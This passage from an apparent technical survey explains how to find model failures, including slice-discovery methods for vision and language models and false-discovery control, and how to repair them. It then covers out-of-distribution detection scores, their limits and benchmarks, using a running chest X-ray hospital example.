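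Images rarely come with a table of features, but another program can create one. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tags images with CLIP, a model that compares images with text descriptions, and then runs SliceLine on the tags. Wrong tags make a failing group look better than it is. Suppose a tagging program marks 500 scans as belonging to the hospital's weak group, but only 300 do. The observed error rate is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 8.4% = 27%, about a third lower than the group's true rate of 40%.

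The true rate can be recovered from a small sample of hand-checked tags. Let p₁ be the share of tagged scans that belong to the group and p₀ the share of untagged scans that don't. Then

true error rate = [e_tagged · p₀ − e_untagged · (1 − p₁)] / (p₁ + p₀ − 1).

With p₁ = 0.60, p₀ = 0.979 and observed error rates of 27.4% and 9.1%, this gives 40% again. The correction assumes that the model errs equally often on scans with right and wrong tags. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this doesn't always hold, which makes sense because a blurred image is hard for both the model and the tagging program. Tagging also covers only features that somebody chose to include.

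### Searching images without a list of features

Domino, a 2022 method, needs no predefined features. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues divide the method into three steps.

First, a model such as CLIP turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. CLIP does the same for text, and a picture of a dog gets numbers similar to those for the phrase "a photo of a dog".

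Second, Domino fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of overlapping clusters and adjusts them until they account for the data as well as possible. Ordinary clustering would use only the embedding uᵢ of each image. Domino also uses the right answer yᵢ and the model's prediction ŷᵢ, and maximises

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(uᵢ | Sⱼ) · [P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)]^γ,

where Sⱼ is the j-th slice. The exponent γ controls how much errors count relative to appearance. Suppose that in slice A, 90% of scans show a collapse and the model predicts "no collapsed lung" on 80%. In slice B the figures are 5% and 90%. For a missed collapse, the bracket is 0.72 in A and 0.045 in B, a ratio of 16. With γ = 10, the ratio becomes about a trillion, which is enough to compete with an embedding of a hundred or more numbers. If γ were zero, Domino would sort scans by appearance alone, and if it were extremely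 large, all missed collapses would end up together whatever they looked like.

Third, Domino compares each slice with the embeddings of many candidate phrases and returns the closest ones as a description.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tried Domino on a network that recognises cars with an AUROC of 99.77%. The network made 155 errors on 50,000 photographs, and they saw no obvious pattern when they scrolled through the errors. Domino returned one slice of 15 images with descriptions that suggested the photographs were taken inside a car, and looking at the images confirmed this. Other slices contained racing cars, police vehicles and vintage trucks, but at least one had no recognisable theme.

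An example like this can't show how many weak groups the search missed. To measure that, the researchers trained thousands of models to fail on groups they had chosen. In one case, they selected photographs so that people with neckties usually wore glasses. The resulting necktie detector was right on about 99% of people without a tie, but on only about half of the people without a tie who wore glasses. Domino found this group, and the ten most typical images in its slice all belonged to the group.

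Across the whole benchmark, embeddings that combine images and text beat those from a single type of data by at least 9 percentage points, and beat the tested model's own internal features by 15. But Domino, the best method in the comparison, missed more than 60% of the coherent groups. If such a search finds nothing, that is therefore weak evidence that the model has no failing subgroups.

Some failures may be especially hard to find this way. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that networks learn during training to disregard differences in how an image was taken. If subtle noise from a particular scanner causes errors, the embedding may contain little trace of it, and the affected scans then won't form a cluster.

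### What newer methods add

Domino's descriptions come from a separate model, so they may not reflect why the tested model failed. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with concept-bottleneck models. These models first predict named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", then predict the class from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE changes each concept by hand to see which ones most affect the prediction, clusters the errors by the scores of those concepts, and names the concepts that define each cluster.

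The usual measure for such methods is Precision@10. For each known failing group, it takes the discovered slice that matches best and counts how many of its ten most typical images belong to the group. On the same concept-bottleneck models, the average results were:

| Dataset | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (land birds or water birds) | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.64 | 0.84 |
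| MetaShift (cats or dogs) | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| MNIST-Sum (sums of two digits) | 0.41 | 1.00 |

This comparison favours CB-SLICE, because in all four tests the list of concepts included the features that defined the failing groups. A hospital that didn't know drains mattered might leave them off the list. When the list does include the relevant concepts, the explanations can be more specific. In one Waterbirds slice, the model mistook land birds for water birds mainly because it had predicted their size wrongly, while it classified most land birds pictured over water correctly.

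Precision@10 doesn't penalise useless slices, so a method that returned two correct slices and 98 meaningless ones could get a perfect score. Scores also vary with the set-up. Konforti and colleagues report between 0.53 and 0.72 for Domino on Waterbirds, depending on the model tested, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, report 1.00 for Domino on the same dataset.

GH-ESD looks for failures on individual objects instead of whole images, because a detector can find nine bicycles in a street scene and miss the tenth. A language model proposes causes of failure, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", and a second model scores how well each object fits each description. GH-ESD keeps a description if the detector fails more often on objects that fit it better.

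The researchers tested GH-ESD on a benchmark they built from over 12,000 images, which annotators spent 1,500 hours annotating. On object detection, GH-ESD had a Precision@10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method, which searches combinations of tags. GH-ESD returned 102 slices, 74% of which were related to a known failure, while the earlier method returned 3,666, of which 36% were.

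Real use is likely to be harder than this benchmark, because it excludes every error outside its listed groups. Proposals from the language model's general knowledge reached 0.62 on their own, while those drawn from patterns in the data reached only 0.21. GH-ESD is therefore better at checking difficulties that people could have guessed than at finding unexpected ones.

In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) extend Domino beyond images to radiology reports and metadata, such as the angle from which the X-ray was taken. They planted three kinds of failure in chest X-ray models. In one, a model for detecting collapsed lungs learned to associate medical devices with the absence of a collapse. The table gives Precision@10, with the share of all errors that belong to the failing group as a baseline.

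| Data used in the search | Device shortcut | Rare viewing angle | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Report and metadata | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Metadata only | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Baseline without a search | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Metadata did best on the rare viewing angle because it records the angle directly. For the device shortcut, adding metadata to images improved the score only from 0.57 to 0.64. The reports also helped identify the cause, because words such as "tube" and "line" stood out in the failing slices. With wrong labels, only three of the seven data combinations tested beat the baseline. These scores are also optimistic, because each is for the best of up to five slices, and picking the best one requires knowing the true slice.

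### Whether people draw the right conclusion

Someone has to work out what the images in a slice have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people do this. The study used 60 slices of results from a network that recognises objects in everyday photographs. The slices covered five kinds of object, including trains and broccoli. Domino produced 20 of them, and PlaneSpot produced another 20. PlaneSpot also clusters images with their errors, but it uses a different embedding and clustering algorithm. The remaining 20 were random selections of misclassified images.

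Fifteen computer-science students each saw 12 slices, without knowing where the slices came from. For each slice, they looked at up to 20 images and described a group on which they thought the model did badly, giving 180 hypotheses. The researchers then looked for other examples that fitted each description, and found enough to check 136 of the hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these examples was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that kind of object.

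| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Standard error (points) | Images fitting the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Users found slices from both algorithms easier to describe than random errors, but about half of their descriptions of PlaneSpot slices were wrong.

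Users' hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when the images were coherent. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted a user's description, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses from the two algorithms. The search itself can cause this. Suppose a model misses 10% of stop signs in all conditions, including 20 of the 200 photographed in snow. An algorithm looking for errors could return exactly those 20 images, even though the model is no more likely to miss a stop sign in snow than elsewhere.

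Users also disagreed with each other. Three people saw each slice. For the two algorithms, all three gave equivalent descriptions only 25% of the time. For 30% of slices, all three descriptions were different.

Some weaknesses in the study probably affect the exact percentages. The researchers searched for matching photographs with CLIP, which Domino also uses, and this may have favoured Domino. They drew those photographs from the same collection the algorithms had searched, so some of the original errors may have counted as confirmation. The 44 hypotheses they couldn't check were about groups with few examples, which overall accuracy is most likely to hide. Radiologists might do better on X-rays than students did on photographs, but nothing in the results suggests that a hospital could skip checking the hypotheses.

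### False discoveries and fresh data

A search that tests many groups will find some that look bad by chance. If the hospital tests 200 groups at the 5% significance level and none of them has a real problem, about 10 will still appear to fail. Chung and colleagues point out that even eight tests give a 34% chance of at least one false discovery.

Chance also makes the problem look larger than it is. Suppose each of the 200 groups has 40 scans and a true error rate of 10%. On average, one of them will have an observed error rate of 25% or more, and a slice-discovery program would rank that group first.

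Stricter tests can reduce false discoveries. SliceFinder uses alpha-investing, which starts with an allowance for false alarms. Each test uses part of the allowance and each discovery adds to it, so users don't need to know the number of tests in advance.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead starts after all the tests are done. It sorts them by p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the group were harmless. To keep false discoveries to about 10% of the findings from 200 groups, it can accept 20 groups as findings if the 20th smallest p-value is at most 0.01. If all 200 groups were harmless, about two would have p-values that low, which is a tenth of 20.

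Sagadeeva and Boehm consider false discoveries unlikely with SliceLine because it requires large slices and people inspect the results. But inspection seems to be weak protection, since people in a study by Johnson and colleagues readily found descriptions for groups that had no real problem.

The safest check is to write down the group's definition and then test it on cases not used in the search. Suppose the hospital collects 50 new patients with a collapsed lung and no drain, and the model misses 20. The error rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 54%. The whole interval is far above the overall rate of 10%, and because this is a single test, it needs no correction for the other 199 groups. The hospital sees about 500 such patients a month, so it could collect 50 in three days, although confirming each diagnosis would take longer.

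The errors in a group that passes this test may still come from wrong labels rather than wrong predictions. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the labels in ChestX-ray14 came from radiology reports, not from checking each image, and that some images taken after treatment still have positive labels. A model that correctly found no collapse on such an image would appear to have missed one. A radiologist should therefore re-examine the new cases before anyone retrains the model.

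### Slices in language models

Developers run the same risk of false discovery when they look for patterns in a language model's mistakes. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes an audit called JANUS to deal with it. The auditor first fixes a list of yes-or-no properties, such as "the question is long", and splits the test questions into two parts. On the first part, JANUS measures how much the error rate differs between questions with and without each property. It then creates decoys by shuffling the yes and no values among the questions, which breaks any real link with the errors.

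The decoys show how large a difference chance can produce. Suppose 6 of 10 real properties and 4 of 200 decoys exceed some threshold. The expected number of false findings among the 6 is 4 × 10/200 = 0.2, or about 3%. JANUS chooses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimated percentage at or below 10%. It reports a property only if the second part of the data shows a difference of at least 10 percentage points in the same direction.

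Repantis and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 160 questions about linked tables. They made some of the questions harder by requiring more lookups, and the model got 65% of those wrong, compared with 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed that needing more lookups and four related properties went with more errors, and that a sixth property went with fewer. It confirmed no properties on samples from MuSiQue and LongBench v2, two public tests of reading and reasoning.

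SliceLine returned groups with high error rates on both public tests. One group in LongBench v2 had a 93% error rate, compared with 51% overall. The group was defined partly by texts having relatively few phrases that name people, places or similar things. In a separate analysis, this property alone was associated with a 36-point higher error rate in the first part of the data but only a 5-point higher rate in the second. The audit didn't test SliceLine's exact combination of properties, so the group could be real, but a developer who had acted on the first result would probably have wasted the effort.

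JANUS also misses most moderate problems at these sample sizes. In simulations, it confirmed a real difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. To be confirmed 80% of the time, a difference had to be about 36 to 47 points. The decoys also don't seem to improve on older statistical methods. When the researchers shuffled the errors to remove any real patterns, JANUS still confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of trials with the LongBench v2 data, compared with 1.4% for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure followed by the same second check. The split into two parts is more useful than the decoys, and it works with any search method.

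Once someone has noticed a possible slice, finding its other members can take a lot of labelling. In active slice discovery, a program repeatedly picks an example, asks a person whether it belongs to the slice, and learns from the answer. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, tested this on online comments, using the internal features of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Asking about the comments the program was least sure of worked best. On several slices, 2% to 10% of the labels gave about the same accuracy as all of them. For comments that readers disagreed with, one version reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of 12,504 labels.

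How much labeling this saves depends on the slice. A few hundred labels were enough for comments about women or Christians, which tend to share vocabulary, but with fewer than 1,000 labels some versions of the program barely improved on "disagree" and "sad" comments. The 85.8% is the best result among many configurations, so it may partly reflect luck. The experiments covered only groups that people had already defined, so they show how to collect more members of a known slice but not how to discover a new one.

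### Repairing a confirmed slice

Once the hospital has confirmed the problem with missing drains, it can collect new data, retrain the model, set a separate threshold for the affected patients, or restrict the model's use.

Collecting more examples of the group is the most direct remedy if the model has seen too few. In ChestX-ray14, only a fifth of the collapsed lungs in the test set had no drain. CB-SLICE can help to recognise such a shortage, because if a model identifies every concept correctly but still predicts the wrong class, that combination of concepts was probably rare in training. But collecting more examples can be slow, and it may not be enough if drains remain a useful clue for most of the training images.

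When retraining, the hospital can also use group-robust training to give more weight to examples it already has. This is practical now that the hospital knows to label drains in its training images. Active slice discovery could reduce the number of scans people have to check.

Zhang and colleagues used GH-ESD to measure the effect of such a repair. They took a detector that often missed bicycles partly hidden by a person, and retrained it with more weight on images from that slice. Its average precision for bicycles, a combined measure of missed objects and false detections, rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on all images with bicycles. These scores cover all bicycles, so we can't tell from them how much detection of the partly hidden ones improved. The two retraining runs also differed in both training method and choice of images, and either could have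 helped.

In tests on image classifiers, equally precise slices could lead to very different accuracy after repair. On CelebA, Domino and another method, FACTS, both had a Precision@10 of 0.90, but accuracy on the worst group after repair was 83% with Domino's slices and 60% with those from FACTS. GH-ESD, with a Precision@10 of 1.00, reached 88%. On Waterbirds, all four methods tested reached between 89% and 90%, and the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

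A separate threshold requires no retraining. The hospital could have the model report a collapse at a lower probability when a scan shows no drain. This would catch more collapses but cause more false alarms, and it can't improve the model's ranking of the scans. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.77 for cases without a drain. If the scores for scans with and without a collapse follow bell curves of equal width, detecting 90% of those collapses would cause false alarms on about 59% of scans without a collapse, compared with about 18% at an AUROC of 0.94. A separate threshold is therefore a better fix for a group whose scores are all too low than for one in which sick and healthy patients have similar scores.

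The hospital can't apply a threshold or restriction directly to this slice, because it defined the slice partly by the diagnosis, which it doesn't know when a new scan arrives. It has to use features available then, such as no drain and a request form that mentions sudden chest pain. The group selected this way will include many patients without a collapsed lung and miss some who have one, so the hospital needs to measure the group's size and error rate again.

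Restricting use is the fastest response, and it works even if nobody understands why the model fails. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a company that delays a new driving model in areas with snow. For the hospital, a restriction could make the model much less useful. If the hospital used it only on patients with a drain, it would be checking for collapsed lungs mostly in people whose doctors had already found one. A narrower restriction would let the model clear patients without a drain only if a radiologist has also looked at the scan.

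These responses can be combined, for example by restricting the model until a retrained version is ready. The retrained version then needs testing on fresh cases from the weak group and from everyone else, because improving performance on one group can worsen it on another. Scans from the 50 patients used to confirm the problem can't be used for this test if they have since gone into the training data.

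## Flagging single inputs unlike the training data

Slice discovery could not have warned the hospital about the 200 children's scans that its model receives each month, because it searches labelled cases and the developers had none from children. An OOD detector instead scores each new input and flags it if the score falls below a threshold. The score is designed to be high for inputs like the training data.

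### Five ways to score an input

Most detectors reuse the classifier. A neural network processes an image in layers. Its second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers called features, and its last layer combines them into the raw scores zₖ. A detector can use either the features or the scores.

**Maximum softmax probability** is the model's confidence in its prediction:

s(x) = maxₖ p(k | x)

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a baseline that flags unfamiliar inputs using the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability a classifier assigns to its top class. The method works to the extent that the model is less confident about unfamiliar inputs than about familiar ones, though they warn that the average maximum probability can be high even on unfamiliar inputs.

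**The energy score** uses the overall size of the raw scores, which the softmax formula discards:

s(x) = ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The energy score is the negative of the energy, so a high score means a familiar input. Suppose an adult's scan has raw scores of 8.6 and 4.0, and a child's scan has raw scores of 3.6 and −1.0. The difference is 4.6 for each scan, so the model is 99% confident about both, but the energy scores are 8.6 and 3.6. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example. A network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles had a confidence of 1.00 on one such photograph and 0.99 on a picture of a house number, but the energy scores were 11.2 and 7.1.

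They argue that ordinary training raises the energy score on the training data. Training tends to do this but doesn't guarantee it, because adding the same constant to all of an input's raw scores shifts the energy score by that constant without changing the training loss.

**Mahalanobis distance** measures how far an input's features lie from those of the nearest class. The developer runs the training scans through the network and computes the mean features μ_c of each class c. The developer also computes a covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the features spread and how they vary together. If e(x) stands for the features of a new input, the score is

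s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

The matrix gives more weight to a deviation in a feature that varies little. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a deviation of 2 in the first adds 1 to the squared distance, while the same deviation in the second adds 16.

**Nearest-neighbour distance** compares the input with individual training examples:

s(x) = −‖e(x) − e(x₍ⱼ₎)‖

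Here x₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th closest training example, and the developer chooses j. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, this method doesn't assume that each class forms a single compact cluster. However, the detector has to store the training features and search them for every new scan.

**Likelihood** requires a second, generative model, which learns what the training images look like as a whole instead of the boundaries between classes. Many generative models can estimate a probability density p(x) for any image, and the score is ln p(x). *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* also describes a variant that flags images the generative model reconstructs badly.

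### Thresholds and false alarms

A developer can set the threshold without any unfamiliar examples. Developers usually score a set of held-back in-distribution scans and choose the threshold that accepts 95% of them. With 1,000 scans, the threshold falls just above the 50th-lowest score. The scans should not come from the training set, because a network's features usually fit its training examples more closely than new ones.

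Measuring how well the detector works requires out-of-distribution (OOD) examples. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 95%. AUROC measures how well the detector separates in-distribution from OOD inputs across all thresholds.

FPR@95 and AUROC can lead to different conclusions about a detector. On a network trained on 10 classes of small photographs, replacing confidence with the energy score cut the average FPR@95 over six OOD datasets from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the six datasets. The network is long outdated, but the point about the measures still holds. A hospital that has already chosen a threshold should look at the errors at that threshold.

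Detection results also depend on how much the OOD inputs differ from the training data. Researchers call an input near OOD if it resembles the training data and far OOD if it plainly doesn't. For a model trained on adult chest X-rays, a child's chest X-ray is near OOD and a photograph of a dog is far OOD. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* cites evidence of a trade-off, with no single method doing best on both.

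Suppose the hospital's detector accepts 95% of the adult scans and 60% of the children's. Each month it flags 500 of the 10,000 adult scans and 80 of the 200 children's scans. Only 14% of the 580 flagged scans are unfamiliar, and the other 120 children's scans pass unnoticed. The flags are still informative, since only 2% of all the scans are children's. But a radiologist who sees about six false alarms for every correct one may stop taking the flags seriously.

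This threshold flags 500 adult scans by design, so even a detector that caught every child's scan would be right in only 29% of its alarms. Flagging fewer adult scans would help, but a detector that doesn't separate the two groups well would then miss most of the children's scans.

### What the scores measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, 2025) argue that adjusting the formulas for out-of-distribution scores will not make the scores reliable. Scores based on a classifier's output measure how uncertain it is about which known class to choose. Scores based on an input's features measure whether those features are unusual for a network trained only to separate the known classes. An input from a different source than the training data can still have ordinary features and be classified with confidence.

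In a simple experiment, a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. The network's features for the dogs almost entirely overlapped those for the cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Telling cats from trucks doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs, so training did not push the network to learn one. Similarly, training a model to find collapsed lungs in adults does not push it to learn features that reveal a patient's age.

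To find out how much of the problem lies in the features, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. This gives it information that no real detector would have. They applied it to four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On the harder OOD datasets, even the oracle could not fully separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The oracle can draw only a flat boundary between the two groups, and a more flexible classifier might separate some of the rest, so the paper goes slightly too far in calling the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method.

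Useful features aren't enough if there is no way to know which ones the detector should use. Using the OOD images to select the most informative combinations of features raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But a selection that helped with one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know what kind of OOD inputs the model will receive can't make this selection in advance.

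Confidence-based scores can flag familiar inputs and miss unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the model is uncertain which label to choose, even though the photographs come from the same source as its training data. When Li and colleagues used these scores to distinguish such images from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped surfaces, which fit none of their classes, as about familiar photographs.

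Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, confidence averaged an FPR@95 of 66.5%. Energy and two similar scores also averaged above 60%, so the hypothetical 60% in the hospital example is not unrealistically high.

They found the same problem in text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither was 96% accurate on familiar sentence pairs. On pairs drawn from image captions, the FPR@95 was 95–96% for all four scores, which is no better than guessing. On pairs made from questions about Wikipedia articles, it was 83–88% in the paper's table but above 92% in the main text.

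A generative model might seem to avoid these problems, because it estimates directly how likely an input is under the training data. In practice, such models sometimes assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to the images they learned from. Li and colleagues explain that a low density isn't the same as a high chance of coming from elsewhere. By Bayes' rule,

p(OOD | x) ∝ p(x | OOD) / p(x),

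and knowing only p(x) leaves the numerator open.

A model that describes familiar inputs more accurately can be worse at detecting unfamiliar ones. In a one-dimensional example, familiar inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0, unfamiliar inputs follow one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs scores each input by its closeness to 0 and has an AUROC of 0.855. A model that wrongly puts the mean at a huge negative number describes the familiar inputs badly, but it ranks lower values as more familiar and has an AUROC of 0.921. The perfect model does worse because it also flags familiar inputs far below 0, where unfamiliar ones almost never occur.

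The same conflict appeared with real images. A density model of ImageNet features got steadily better at detecting new classes as the researchers made it less accurate. A modern image generator trained on ImageNet detected nature photographs reasonably well but failed badly on pictures of textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately despite never having seen any.

### Training on outliers

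If a classifier has no reason to learn what separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, developers can try to give it one. Outlier exposure adds a set of outliers to the training data and rewards the model for being uncertain about them:

loss = E_in[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α · E_out[ℓ(f(x′), uniform)]

The first term is the ordinary loss on labelled examples. The second, weighted by α, is lowest when the model gives every class the same probability on an outlier x′.

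Liu, Owens and colleagues used a related method that trains the energy score on a large collection of web images, and cut the average FPR@95 on benchmarks from 33% to 3%. They reported similar accuracy on familiar images.

Li and colleagues tested ordinary outlier exposure on a network for small photographs. It improved detection on most datasets with new classes, but reduced accuracy by more than 10 percentage points on images of familiar classes under covariate shift, such as blur or noise. Accuracy on ordinary images also fell. The training had made the network uncertain about a wide range of inputs, including some it could otherwise have classified correctly. A hospital that used scans from other manufacturers' machines as outliers could make its model less accurate on scans from one of those machines if it later bought one.

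Developers can instead add an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network then correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

This suggests choosing outliers that resemble the inputs expected in deployment. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write the outliers. They added this synthetic text as an extra class when training text classifiers for two tasks, detecting toxic comments and harmful chatbot responses. On far-OOD text (maths and programming problems), the FPR@95 was 0%. On near-OOD text, it was 10% and 13% for the toxicity classifier and 56% and 66% for the harm classifier, compared with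 70–93% for confidence and energy scores. In the worst case, however, the harm classifier's accuracy on its main task fell from 83.5% to 68.9%.

The researchers trained a separate detector for each kind of outlier, so these results don't show how well a detector would handle an unanticipated kind. When a hospital can anticipate the unfamiliar inputs, it may not need a detector. For example, the patient's date of birth is normally in the record, and a rule that diverts everyone under 18 would catch all 200 children's scans without flagging any adults.

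### How far the criticism reaches

The disagreement is partly about what detection is for. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in recent research from recognising new classes to predicting which inputs a model will get wrong. Uncertainty about the label is relevant to that newer goal. For example, the same three labels apply to the sentence pairs from image captions, so flagging a pair that the model labels correctly would only waste a reviewer's time. But this defence of using label uncertainty doesn't apply to the dogs or the striped surfaces, because every available label is wrong for them.

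Detection also works better on far-OOD inputs. In tests by Li and colleagues, a detector based on the largest raw score missed about half of the texture images and about three-quarters of the images from new ImageNet-like classes. Adding a confidence score to a Mahalanobis score helped some networks on textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two datasets.

Large-scale pre-training also helps, because a network trained on more varied images learns more features that might separate new inputs from old ones. On the new ImageNet-like classes, small and medium-sized networks of an older design had FPR@95 values of 77–86%. The largest network tested, pre-trained on internet-scale data, had values between 45% and 56%, depending on the score. Even for this network, the oracle's error was above 5%, and real detectors did considerably worse.

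Some of the apparent gains from pre-training come from contamination. Several of the best networks had been pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet that contains the supposedly unfamiliar images. Their detection scores jumped, although their accuracy on the familiar classes barely changed. Having seen similar images before helps users in practice, but it means that the test no longer measures how the detector handles something new.

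### Limits on what any detector can learn

These experiments leave open whether a better method could succeed everywhere. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), studied this mathematically. Suppose a share π of new inputs is unfamiliar, and let R(h) be the average loss of a detector h on the resulting mixture, where the detector must also classify the familiar inputs. An algorithm A receives n familiar training examples S. Detection is learnable if, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration,

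E[R(A(S)) − inf_h R(h)] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0 as n grows.

With enough training data, the algorithm must come as close as desired to the best available detector, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are.

If familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, this is impossible for any useful family of detectors. Suppose a model is trained only on adults' scans, and some teenagers' scans look exactly like those of small adults. Whether it is better to flag such a scan depends on how many teenagers' scans the model will receive, and the training data contains no information about that.

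Detection can be impossible even when inputs from the training distribution never overlap with inputs from outside it. A finite training set leaves gaps, and the data don't show whether an input that falls in a gap comes from the training distribution or from elsewhere. Fang and colleagues prove this under mild conditions for detector families of limited complexity. They also show that detection is learnable in some cases, such as when images clearly differ from the training data in both content and style. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend the analysis to AUROC and again conclude that no single algorithm will work in all situations.

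Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, even without limits on the detector's complexity. But they prove that it becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input lies more than a fixed distance τ from all familiar ones. Their detector accepts anything within τ of a training example and flags the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the familiar region. This is essentially a nearest-neighbour detector, so the theorem gives that method some support.

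The guarantee has two practical weaknesses. The number of examples needed to fill the region can grow extremely fast with the number of features, and the required gap may not exist, since no fixed distance separates the chest of a 17-year-old from that of an 18-year-old. But an impossibility theorem describes the worst case, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may work reasonably well because real data are more orderly than the theorems require.

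### Recent tests on images

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran one of the cleanest tests so far in *ICONIC-444*. They photographed over 3.1 million small objects falling through an industrial sorting machine, in 444 classes such as almonds, varieties of wheat and pieces of glass. They trained networks on four food-sorting tasks and compared 22 detection methods. Near-OOD inputs were other foods, and far-OOD inputs were non-food objects. "Extreme" inputs were unrelated photographs from public collections, and synthetic inputs imitated camera faults and corrupted data. The table gives the average FPR@95 for the four tested scores that match the formulas above and for the best method overall.

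| Method | Near | Far | Extreme | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 69% | 61% | 57% | 62% |
| Energy | 60% | 49% | 56% | 54% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 37% | 20% | 24% |
| Nearest neighbours | 44% | 34% | 19% | 20% |
| GRAM | 36% | 20% | 0% | 0.4% |

GRAM checks whether pairs of features in several layers of the network occur together in the usual way. It was the best method in every category but still made some surprising errors. In the almond-sorting task, one network with GRAM let through 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts at the 95% threshold.

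Feature-based methods did much better here than confidence or energy. Li and colleagues, by contrast, describe confidence as highly competitive on existing benchmarks. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the difference to their images, which show a single object against a constant background and so produce more regular features than everyday photographs. Chest X-rays are also fairly standardised, so feature-based methods may suit them, but a hospital would have to test this on its own scans. Larger networks had no clear advantage in this study, unlike in the ImageNet tests.

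The paper also recommends reporting FPR@99, because few businesses can accept rejecting 5% of good products. At the 99% threshold, GRAM let through 55% of near-OOD inputs, compared with 36% at the 95% threshold. The 99% threshold could still suit the hospital better. If the same rates applied to its scans, the 95% threshold would flag 500 adult scans and about 129 children's scans, while the 99% threshold would flag 100 adult scans and about 91 children's scans. The hospital would miss 38 more children's scans but avoid 400 false alarms, and the share of correct alarms would rise from 20% to 48%.

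Lin and colleagues instead tested whether vision-language models still answer correctly when a familiar kind of object is inconspicuous or has an unusual form. They asked 10 models whether an image contained a given object, such as a car. Accuracy was typically 20–30% lower on the hardest cases than on ordinary ones. For GPT-4o, the best commercial model tested, it was 26% lower.

This is weak evidence about detection, because none of the models had to flag an unfamiliar input. The images came from standard collections, and the researchers chose as hard cases the objects that two older vision-language models matched poorly with their names, so some drop in accuracy was built into the test. GPT-4o and the other models tested are also outdated. The results do show that a model can have difficulty with an input from a common category, and a detector designed to find new categories might miss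 such an input.

### Unfamiliar failures in language models

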